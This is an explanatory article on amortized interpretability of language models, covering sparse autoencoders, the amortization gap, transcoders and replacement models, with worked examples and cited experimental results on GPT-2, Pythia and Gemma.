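# Amortized interpretability: sparse dictionaries, transcoders and replacement models

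## Why questions about a network's internals are expensive

Amortized interpretability is a way of studying what happens inside a neural network. Researchers spend computing time once to train a second network that re-expresses the first one's computation in units people can read. Each later question about the original network then takes little computation. The approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of how a model computes an output, whereas behavioural testing records only which outputs follow which inputs. Most of the work concerns large language models, which predict text one piece at a time. A query is a single question about a model's computation on one prompt, typically why it produced a particular word.

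Answering a question about a network's internals takes work even with full access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Anyone with the weights can rerun the model and record every intermediate value exactly, but those values are unlabelled, and a large one may have had no effect on the output. A researcher still has to find out what an internal value represents and what it caused.

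### The parts of a transformer

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the picture of the stream as a shared channel that all the model's parts read from and write to. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), so that

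stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so it makes sense to speak of one part's contribution.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. For each position, a head scores the positions it may draw on and passes the scores through softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights summing to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to mix information from those positions, then adds the result to the stream.

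The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at that position, the W's and b's are weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. Transformers also rescale the stream before passing it to each part, which is called normalization.

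After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token, so explaining why the model favored a token means explaining why its logit was higher than the others.

Even GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers, 1,200 attention heads, about 307,000 neurons and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide.

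### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Interpreting individual neurons sometimes works in image classifiers, where some neurons respond to curves at a certain angle and to little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length treatment of deep-learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Knowing that it was active on a prompt is not enough to determine which of its meanings, if any, mattered there.

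The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because an active concept makes concepts with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, they rarely interfere with each other and the overlap does little harm.

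In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five properties of artificial data, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

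*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general situation as one in which a network has far more concepts than neurons, but far fewer concepts active at once than neurons. When concepts outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic.

Superposition is the leading explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, but it is less certain whether it occurs in real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their toy results generalise. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

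If neurons are the wrong units, whatever the reason, the weights contain no list of the right ones, and researchers have to search for them. In practice, they do this by training a dictionary, a large set of features of which only a few are active on any token. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They train the dictionary once per model, and this takes more compute than any other step in the strategy.

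### What it costs to measure a cause

Even if the units were readable, a researcher would not know which of them produced the output, since later layers may ignore a strongly active unit or cancel its effect. The standard way to find out is activation patching, also known as causal tracing, in which the researcher changes one internal value, runs the rest of the model, and observes how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants in use and little agreement on how to choose among them, but all share this core procedure.

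Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates it with GPT-2 Small and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A second, corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher

1. runs the model on the original prompt and saves all its activations;
2. runs it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrites one activation with the saved value;
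3. measures how far the logit of "Mary" has risen relative to that of "John".

If overwriting a single value flips the answer, that value carried enough of the relevant information. Nanda repeated the test at every layer and position of the residual stream to follow that information through the model. In the early layers it sits at the second "John", the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

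Each test needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to logits. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), patching k components over n prompts takes on the order of n × k forward passes. Testing every head in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs for Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing every pair would mean running about 2.8 trillion tokens through the model to explain its behaviour on that one prompt.

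The results also help little with the next question, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Nanda's comparison shows where the model keeps the identity of the person who gives the bag, but by design not how it recognises that a name should come next, since both prompts call for a name. A researcher who wants to know that must build another pair of prompts and repeat the sweep.

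Attribution patching removes most of this cost by approximation. It treats the model as if it were linear near the corrupted run. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the rate at which the output score would change with every activation at once. The estimated effect of a patch is then

(original activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the score

summed over the entries of the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything the formula needs, for every component in the model. The number of passes stays the same however many components the researcher wants to score, and only some cheap multiplication grows. Nanda put the saving for the heads of GPT-2 XL at a factor of about 30,000. He presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests, and warned that it does badly when the patch is large, as with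 a whole residual stream.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak correlation between estimated and real patching effects for connections between components (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice the true size. Kramár and colleagues found two ways the method misses components that matter. In one, an attention weight is so close to zero or one that its gradient is nearly zero, although the full patch would change the weight a great deal. In the other, a component's direct effect on the output almost cancels its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in either makes the estimated total far too small. To address these, they recompute the softmax exactly and repeat the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed at a time, which adds as many backward passes as the model has layers. They also recommend checking the highest-scoring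 components by activation patching, which is practical because the list is short. This check catches false positives but not important components whose low scores kept them off the list.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate the main error further downstream, in how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They estimate this error from second derivatives and correct it only for components that a reliability score marks as doubtful. An older remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Zhang and Wang report that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Both methods can improve accuracy, but researchers have to run them again for every new task.

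### Paying once

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show on a small scale how exact measurements from a few prompts can be reused on others. They noticed that attribution patching tends to misjudge a component in a similar way on every prompt of the same task. So they patched components exactly on a few calibration prompts, learned each component's typical error, and applied the correction to prompts they had not measured. On a factual-completion task, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. They project that the calibration would save as much computation as it uses within a few thousand prompts.

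Accountants call this amortization: spreading a one-time cost over the uses it makes possible. In its plainest form,

average cost per query = F/N + q

where F is the one-time cost, N is the number of queries and q is the cost of each query once the investment is in place. With invented figures, let F be 1,000 GPU-hours and q a hundredth of a GPU-hour. A hundred queries then cost about 10 GPU-hours each, and ten thousand cost 0.11 each. If answering the same question by direct experiment costs c, the investment pays off once N exceeds F/(c − q). With c at one GPU-hour, that happens after 1,010 queries. More queries keep lowering the average, but never below q.

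F is modest for a calibration table for one task and much larger for a dictionary for a whole model, but the dictionary is meant to provide readable units and a way to compute their effects on one another with little computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for this investment in explicitly economic terms. The team, at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that stands in for a model's MLP layers. The model with this substitution is called a replacement model. The team acknowledges that training can require significant up-front cost and effort, which is then "amortized over its application to circuit discovery", where a circuit is a chain of interacting features behind an output. They judged that the gain in clarity justified the investment, but add that stand-ins that take less to train,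 or even the model's own neurons, can still give useful results.

The argument for the strategy, spelled out, has five premises.

1. **Training is affordable.** Someone who wants to study a given model can pay F for a dictionary large enough to be useful.
2. **Queries become cheap.** With the dictionary in place, q is far below the cost of answering the same question by direct experiment. A fair count of q includes the hours a person spends reading the result.
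3. **Researchers ask enough queries while the dictionary is still valid.** A dictionary belongs to one set of weights. If the developer trains the model further or retires it, N may stop growing. One public indication of demand comes from Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who reported, for a group spanning five organisations, that users of the website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs, each the record of one such query.
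4. **The dictionary captures most of the relevant computation.** Features that rebuild a layer's output only partly leave a remainder, and the cause of the token in question may lie there.
5. **The replacement's steps are the model's steps.** Two networks can produce the same output by different routes. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model may use other mechanisms than the original, and they test for this by perturbing features and comparing how the two respond. They call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

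Whether F/N + q is less than c depends on the upfront work F, the work per question q and the number of questions N. It does not depend on whether the replacement model captures the main causes or follows the same steps as the original network. Researchers could therefore save a lot of work and still get answers that miss the main cause or hold only for the replacement model.

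## Sparse autoencoders and amortized inference

The most common way to train a dictionary is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's recorded activations from a few active features. Researchers usually train an SAE on the residual stream at a single layer. It describes the activations at that layer but not what the next layer does with them, which transcoders are designed to describe.

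### What training produces

The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature values f, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the W's and b's, and σ is a nonlinear function. The list f is much longer than x. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small for *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. In that SAE, x has 768 entries and f has 16,896, of which an average of about 36 are active per token. This average is the SAE's L0. Each feature has its own column of W_dec, called its direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value, plus the constant b_dec.

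The training loss, as Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) write it in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, has two main terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) grows with the number or size of the active features, and a larger λ gives a sparser code with a worse reconstruction. A common choice for S is the sum of the feature values, known as an L1 penalty. Three nonlinearities are in wide use:

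- ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to keep the code sparse.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. It penalizes the size of a feature value as well as its presence, so the SAE learns to give active features values that are too small. TopK and JumpReLU limit the number of active features more directly and mostly avoid shrinkage.

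Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary and an encoder together. The dictionary, W_dec, determines which features exist, and the encoder computes which of them are active in a given activation. A researcher can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a slower method of finding the active features. Comparing the two methods shows how much accuracy is lost by using the faster encoder.

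### Solving for the code on every input

The slower method is older than the SAE. In sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in the 1990s to model natural images, there is no encoder. Given a dictionary D, with one direction per column, the researcher looks for the code z that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

for this particular x, and starts again for the next one. The standard algorithm, ISTA, begins with all values at zero and repeats the update

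z ← max(z − α(Dᵀ(Dz − x) + λ), 0)

where α is a step size. Each round computes what the current code fails to explain, raises the features that point towards the missing part, lowers all of them slightly because of the penalty, and sets anything negative to zero. FISTA is a faster version. Matching pursuit is greedier: it picks the dictionary entry that best matches the input, subtracts that entry's contribution, picks the best match for what remains, and stops after a fixed number of picks. To learn D as well, sparse coding alternates between solving for the codes and adjusting the dictionary.

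All these methods account for overlap between features. Once one feature has explained part of the input, another feature with a similar direction has less left to explain. A ReLU encoder, by contrast, computes each feature's value from x alone.

Overlap matters because of superposition. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, implies that the number of dimensions needed grows only slowly with the number of concepts, provided that few are active and the recovery method is nonlinear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) works out a case with a million concepts and 100 active at once, where nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. An SAE encoder applies only one nonlinearity, after a single linear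 map.

The encoder amortizes the search. During training it learns to approximate the code a search would find, and then encoding each new activation takes one matrix multiplication and a threshold. The resulting drop in accuracy is the amortization gap. For one input, it is the loss with the encoder's code minus the lowest loss that any code achieves with the same dictionary.

### Three directions in a plane

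A case small enough to check by hand shows what the encoder can miss. Take three feature directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.866)

Each direction has length 1 and lies 60 degrees from the next, and d₂ = d₁ + d₃. Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, at any positive strength. Every input then lies on one of three rays from the origin. A per-input search limited to one feature tries each direction in turn. Only the correct direction reconstructs the input exactly, so the search always identifies the active feature.

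Now give d₂ an encoder unit that computes w·x for some fixed vector w and fires when the result exceeds a threshold θ of zero or more. If it fires for d₂ at strength 1, then

w·d₁ + w·d₃ = w·d₂ > θ

and at least one of the terms on the left is greater than θ/2. Doubling that feature's strength doubles its term, which then exceeds θ. So the unit meant for d₂ also fires for d₁ or d₃ at strength 2. With w = d₂ and θ = 0.8, for example, d₂ at strength 1 scores 1 and d₁ at strength 1 scores 0.5, as intended, but d₁ at strength 2 scores 1 as well. No other w or θ gets round this. A threshold below zero is worse, because the unit then misfires at strength 1.

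TopK with k = 1 does get around it. If each of three units uses its own feature's direction as w, then d₁ at strength 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and −1. TopK keeps the unit for d₁ and sets the other two to zero, even though the unit for d₂ has a positive score. A stronger input multiplies all three scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

### A proof that one pass is not enough

In that example only one feature is active at a time. O'Neill and colleagues proved that when two or more can be active together, an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code exactly. Their theorem assumes N features, at most K of them active, with K ≥ 2. The active features add up to an activation with M entries, where M is smaller than N but large enough for compressed sensing to recover every such code in principle.

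The proof, simplified to positive feature values, runs as follows.

1. Present feature i alone. The encoder must return its true value.
2. Present features i and j together. Before the nonlinearity everything is linear, so the score of feature i is its true value plus whatever feature j adds to that score. The right answer hasn't changed, so feature j must add zero.
3. The same holds for every pair. Each of the N scores therefore responds to its own feature and to no other, which requires N independent directions of information.
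4. The encoder sees only the M numbers in the activation, and a linear map can't turn M numbers into more than M independent ones. Since M is less than N, no such encoder exists.

O'Neill and colleagues give the proof for ReLU, but the argument about pairs works for any nonlinearity that leaves the surviving values unchanged, including TopK and JumpReLU. TopK can therefore pick the right features, as it does in the plane, and still get some of their strengths wrong.

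The theorem is a worst-case statement about exact recovery. It does not quantify the error, so an encoder could still be nearly right on almost every activation a real model produces. It also does not cover multilayer or iterative encoders. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs, compatible with their own, that a one-layer encoder usually finds the active features when the codes are random and training starts close to the true dictionary.

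### How much accuracy a better encoder buys

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 true features, three active at a time, squeezed into 8 dimensions. They compared four ways of finding the code:

- an ordinary SAE encoder;
- an MLP encoder, which has an extra hidden layer;
- sparse coding, which solves for each code and learns its own dictionary;
- an SAE's dictionary with a per-input search in place of its encoder.

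The score was the mean correlation between the recovered features and the true ones they match best, so that 1 is perfect.

When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. When they supplied the true dictionary, leaving only the codes to find, MLPs beat the SAE by nearly 10%, and the per-input search did best. In the realistic case, where each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10% at recovering the codes, using about as much total computation as an MLP encoder with 256 hidden units. In this case the MLP had only a slight advantage over the SAE, and searching with the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as using the SAE's own encoder.

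In a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and the true codes as training targets, the gap between MLP and SAE was slightly wider. Every MLP, whatever its width, passed the SAE's final score after about 3 × 10¹⁴ training operations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, sparse coding still performed best, but by a smaller margin.

The paper also gives formulas for the compute each query needs. For a dictionary the size of the one for GPT-2 Small, an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units takes about six times as many operations per token as the SAE. One round of per-input search takes about as many operations as a full pass through the SAE's encoder and decoder, so 100 rounds take about 100 times as many. The abstract's phrase "minimal compute increases" fairly describes some of the training comparisons, but not a long search on every query.

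Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so O'Neill and colleagues used indirect measures for GPT-2 Small. They trained three systems on 406 million tokens. The per-input search was LCA, an algorithm in which active features suppress overlapping ones, run for 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each of 500 features per system, and a second copy predicted from the description which new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score measures how good those predictions were.

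| Encoder | Normalized error | L0 | Dead features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed the activations slightly better with fewer active features, and GPT-4o described its features much more successfully. It also had twice as many dead features, which never or almost never activate. LCA should have had the smallest amortization gap, yet its features were no easier to describe than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. LCA's code was also much sparser after they dropped tiny values, so the results aren't directly comparable. They have no explanation for the MLP's advantage. The experiment shows that a stronger encoder can produce features that are easier to describe, but it is weak evidence that the amortization gap limited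 the SAE.

One argument for keeping the encoder weak is that a powerful encoder could compute something from the activation that the model never computes, which would then be mistaken for a feature of the model. O'Neill and colleagues consider this worry overly restrictive, since the activations come out of many layers of attention and MLPs. An F1 score can't resolve the disagreement, because a feature that the model never uses may still be easy to describe.

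### Encoder or dictionary

If the encoder were the main problem, a researcher could fix an existing SAE by keeping its dictionary and replacing the encoder with a search. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this on artificial data, training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. An encoder that has learned to detect concept 1 partly from the presence of concept 2 then fails on the new pair.

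FISTA with the true dictionary did very well at every scale tested, up to 10,000 concepts, and a simple classifier on its codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. FISTA with the SAE's dictionary gave no meaningful improvement over the SAE's encoder, whether it started from zero or from the encoder's output. Many of the SAE's directions were substantially wrong, and FISTA can't find a concept whose direction isn't in the dictionary.

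More data did not help the SAEs. On a problem with 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning with FISTA improved from a correlation of about 0.5 with the true concepts to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples. The SAEs stayed behind however many examples they had. But the classical method did worse on problems with many more concepts. With 5,000 concepts it did about as badly as the SAEs, and with 10,000 its correlation fell to about 0.3.

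This is consistent with the results of O'Neill and colleagues, who also found that per-input search helped when it used the true dictionary but hardly at all when it used the SAE's. This is probably because an SAE learns its directions together with its encoder, so a limited encoder has already influenced the dictionary by the end of training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the amortization of dictionary learning. If they are right, more search at query time won't remove the bottleneck, because the dictionary is already fixed by then.

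The evidence from real models is thinner. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, classifiers reached an average accuracy of 95.8% on codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% on TopK SAE codes and 95.6% on the raw activations. The classical method beat the SAE on all eight tasks, but its average was less than 0.2 points above that of the raw activations. These tasks also don't withhold combinations of concepts, so they don't show whether the failure on new combinations occurs in language models.

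### Refining the encoder's answer

In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute several known defects of SAEs, as well as inaccurate codes, to the shared encoder. The defects include dead features, splitting (several features share one concept) and absorption (a specific feature takes over some of a general one's cases). To test this, they compared three kinds of inference: fully amortized, which uses the encoder alone; semi-amortized, which improves the encoder's output with a few ISTA steps; and non-amortized, which runs ISTA from scratch. They report that the defects became significantly milder as inference relied less on the encoder.

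A third-party summary, Papernotes' *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the figures in the table below and some details of the design. Sun and colleagues used the same decoder for all three kinds of inference and adjusted λ to keep the number of active features similar. The splitting score is the gain in F1 when a classifier for a concept can use two features instead of one.

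| Model and method | Normalized error | Dead features | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK, encoder alone | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK, encoder plus ISTA | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU, encoder alone | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU, encoder plus ISTA | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

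Pythia is a small open model with 160 million parameters. On these figures, refinement removed more than 90% of the dead features in the Pythia SAE and about 40% of the absorption. In the Gemma SAE, absorption disappeared, but the number of dead features hardly changed.

The Pythia baseline looks suspicious because its normalized error is above 1, which usually means that a constant guess would reconstruct the activations better. The encoder was barely working before the refinement, so some of the improvement may come from repairing a bad encoder, and refinement would help a well-trained one less.

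Other results in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, an October 2026 paper, are less favourable. Running ISTA from scratch made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and produced more dead features for a standard SAE on Pythia. Extra ISTA steps improved reconstruction for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that shares its budget across a batch of tokens, but barely changed how well the features served as classifiers. Similarly, in Papernotes, going from 5 to 50 steps with BatchTopK cut the error from 0.477 to 0.046, while absorption went from 0.110 to 0.121. However, in the October paper, less amortized inference on Pythia generally gave better results when Sun and colleagues intervened on features.

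*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, instead attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty. Since every pig is a mammal, marking a pig with one feature gives a sparser code than marking "pig" and "mammal" separately. A per-input search minimises the same penalty more thoroughly, so it is unlikely to cure absorption. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual loss for image models scores each patch separately, so it does not favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. Defects like these come from the objective, so they would remain even if the amortization gap were zero.

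Sun and colleagues' experiments are reasonable evidence that the shared encoder leaves some usable features inactive, but they don't show that it causes all the defects.

Running ISTA on every token is expensive, so Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise, LocA-SAE (short for Local Amortized SAE). As Papernotes describes it, they

1. train an ordinary SAE;
2. collect the inputs that activate each feature, scale them to length 1, and measure how widely their directions spread;
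3. sort the features by this spread into eight groups;
4. give each group its own encoder and its own TopK limit, ranging from 6 active features down to 1, and train further with one shared decoder.

The spread is 1 − ‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the scaled inputs. It is 0 if the inputs all point the same way and approaches 1 as they cancel out. Sun and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign that a feature is polysemantic.

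A query still takes a single pass, and the extra computation happens during training. On Pythia, LocA-SAE had the lowest defect scores in the table, but its error was about five times that of the refined TopK SAE. If each group's encoder computes only that group's features, the separate limits probably matter more than the separate encoders, because each row of an ordinary encoder matrix already computes a single feature. On Gemma, LocA-SAE also got rid of dead features, but its features did worse as classifiers than a standard SAE's, according to the October paper.

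### A dictionary of stored activations

Leask and colleagues go further and drop the trained encoder altogether, along with gradient training of the dictionary. In their method, inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), the dictionary entries are activations that the model produced on real text. Construction starts from a few common activations and then goes through the training text once. For each new activation, the algorithm

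1. approximates it by matching pursuit with the entries collected so far;
2. measures the squared error of the approximation;
3. adds the activation to the dictionary, scaled to length 1, if the error is above a chosen limit.

The limit determines the size of the dictionary. A stricter one gives more entries and a better reconstruction.

Building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1% of the time and data that training an SAE needs. For GPT-2, an SAE takes hours to train and an ITDA dictionary takes minutes. Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, at a time when the largest model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion.

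Each entry also comes with a label, the prompt and token that produced it, whereas an SAE feature has no label until someone studies what activates it. These labels make it possible to compare two models, because the same prompt and token can appear in both dictionaries even though the activations themselves have nothing in common. Leask and colleagues measured the overlap between such dictionaries and used it to match corresponding layers, with better results than earlier similarity measures. But an activation from real text is usually a mixture of several concepts, and the label doesn't identify which of them matters when the entry appears in the code for another token.

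ITDA's main weakness relative to SAEs is reconstruction. Leask and colleagues replaced a model's activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. ITDA was similar to SAEs or slightly worse on Pythia models, and substantially worse on Gemma-2. Scores from automated descriptions of the features were comparable for the two methods.

ITDA also requires more computation per query. For each pick, matching pursuit compares the remaining part of the activation with every dictionary entry, so a straightforward implementation with 40 picks takes about 40 times as long to find a code as an SAE encoder with the same number of features. For GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 16,896 entries, that is roughly a billion operations per token, about four times as many as running the model itself.

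In the formula F/N + q, ITDA cuts F by about 99% and raises q. By a rough calculation for the same dictionary, training an SAE on 400 million tokens takes around 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, including running GPT-2 to collect the activations. At an extra billion operations per token, ITDA would use up its advantage after about 170 million tokens, or more than a million prompts of 100 tokens each. Scanning 13 million tokens, the size of the test set from which O'Neill and colleagues drew examples to describe their features, would use less than a tenth of the saving. At this scale, the extra computation per query is rarely a reason to prefer an SAE, but ITDA's poorer reconstruction on models like Gemma-2 may be.

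## Transcoders and replacement models

A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe the step from input to output. A researcher can also train one SAE before the MLP and another after it and list the active features on each side, but can't tell from those lists which input features caused which output features.

### Why the MLP gets in the way

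The MLP's neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small, all lie between the two SAEs. The direction of an SAE feature usually mixes contributions from many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinearity. Patching or gradients can measure the connection between two features, but only for one prompt at a time.

A single neuron shows why. Let p and s be the values of two features before the MLP, and let the neuron compute ReLU(p + s − 1). Raising p from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron at 0 if s is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if s is 1. The effect of p on anything after the neuron therefore depends on what else is in the text.

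Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that this feature activates a later one, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname is present.

The input to a single neuron is simpler because, before the nonlinearity, it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, with the same weights for every prompt. If neurons were easy to interpret, a researcher could learn a lot about how they interact from the weights alone. Transcoders also have weights that are fixed across prompts, but they use more units, which are sparsely active and easier to interpret.

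### From MLP input to MLP output

Other researchers had proposed the idea before 2024 without exploring it in detail. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU SAE, but a different target. An SAE has to rebuild its input x, and a transcoder has to produce what the MLP would have produced from x. With z for the feature values and TC(x) for the transcoder's output, training minimises

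‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which the feature adds to the residual stream when active. The two vectors can have different meanings. For example, a feature could respond to the name of a country and add the direction for its capital.

Dunefsky and colleagues used this to compute how much one feature contributes to another. For a feature i in one layer and a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ is the encoder vector of j.

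1. If feature j is active, its value is eⱼ·x plus a constant, where x is the stream it reads.
2. The stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers have written, so eⱼ·x is a sum with one term for each earlier part of the model.
3. If the transcoder is a good approximation, the earlier MLP's term is roughly the sum of its active features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by the feature's value.
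4. Feature i therefore contributes zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ).

The factor zᵢ varies with the prompt, but the product dᵢ·eⱼ is input-invariant because it depends only on the trained weights. If the product is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to feature j when zᵢ is 4, and nothing when feature i is inactive. If the product is negative, feature i inhibits feature j. The formula ignores normalization, which rescales the stream by an amount that also depends on the prompt.

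Features at different tokens interact through attention. If a head moves information from the token of feature i to the token of feature j, the contribution becomes

attention weight × zᵢ × (eⱼ·W_OV dᵢ)

where W_OV is a fixed matrix that describes what the head copies. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weight as given and don't explain why the head attended to that token. To trace a circuit, they start from one feature, find its largest contributors, and repeat the process for each of them.

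Even without a prompt, the fixed weights show which tokens activate a feature directly. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by a token's starting vector gives that token's score. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

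### How transcoders compare with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, with about 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one MLP's output with that of the transcoder or SAE and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. For a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on all three models, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. However, they chose the learning rate for both by a search on transcoders alone, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

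They also looked at 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M, in mixed order and without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four SAE features. The two kinds were about equally interpretable in this small sample.

In the more distinctive test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature does from its connections, without reading any text that activates it. One feature in GPT-2 Small had connections leading back to features for semicolons, opening parentheses, surnames, and years such as 1973. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic citations in parentheses, and confirmed this by reading the text that most strongly activated it.

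Dunefsky and colleagues then examined a circuit that others had studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours years after 37. In one important layer, they kept a limited number of transcoder features and set the rest to zero, then did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP, so its description of the circuit was shorter but incomplete.

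### Transcoders that write to many layers

Covering a whole model with these transcoders takes one per layer. These per-layer transcoders (PLTs) tend to produce long chains of similar features. In many models the residual stream grows rapidly from layer to layer, and normalization then shrinks older information relative to newer information. Later layers have to amplify a concept to keep it readable, and each layer's transcoder needs its own feature to do so.

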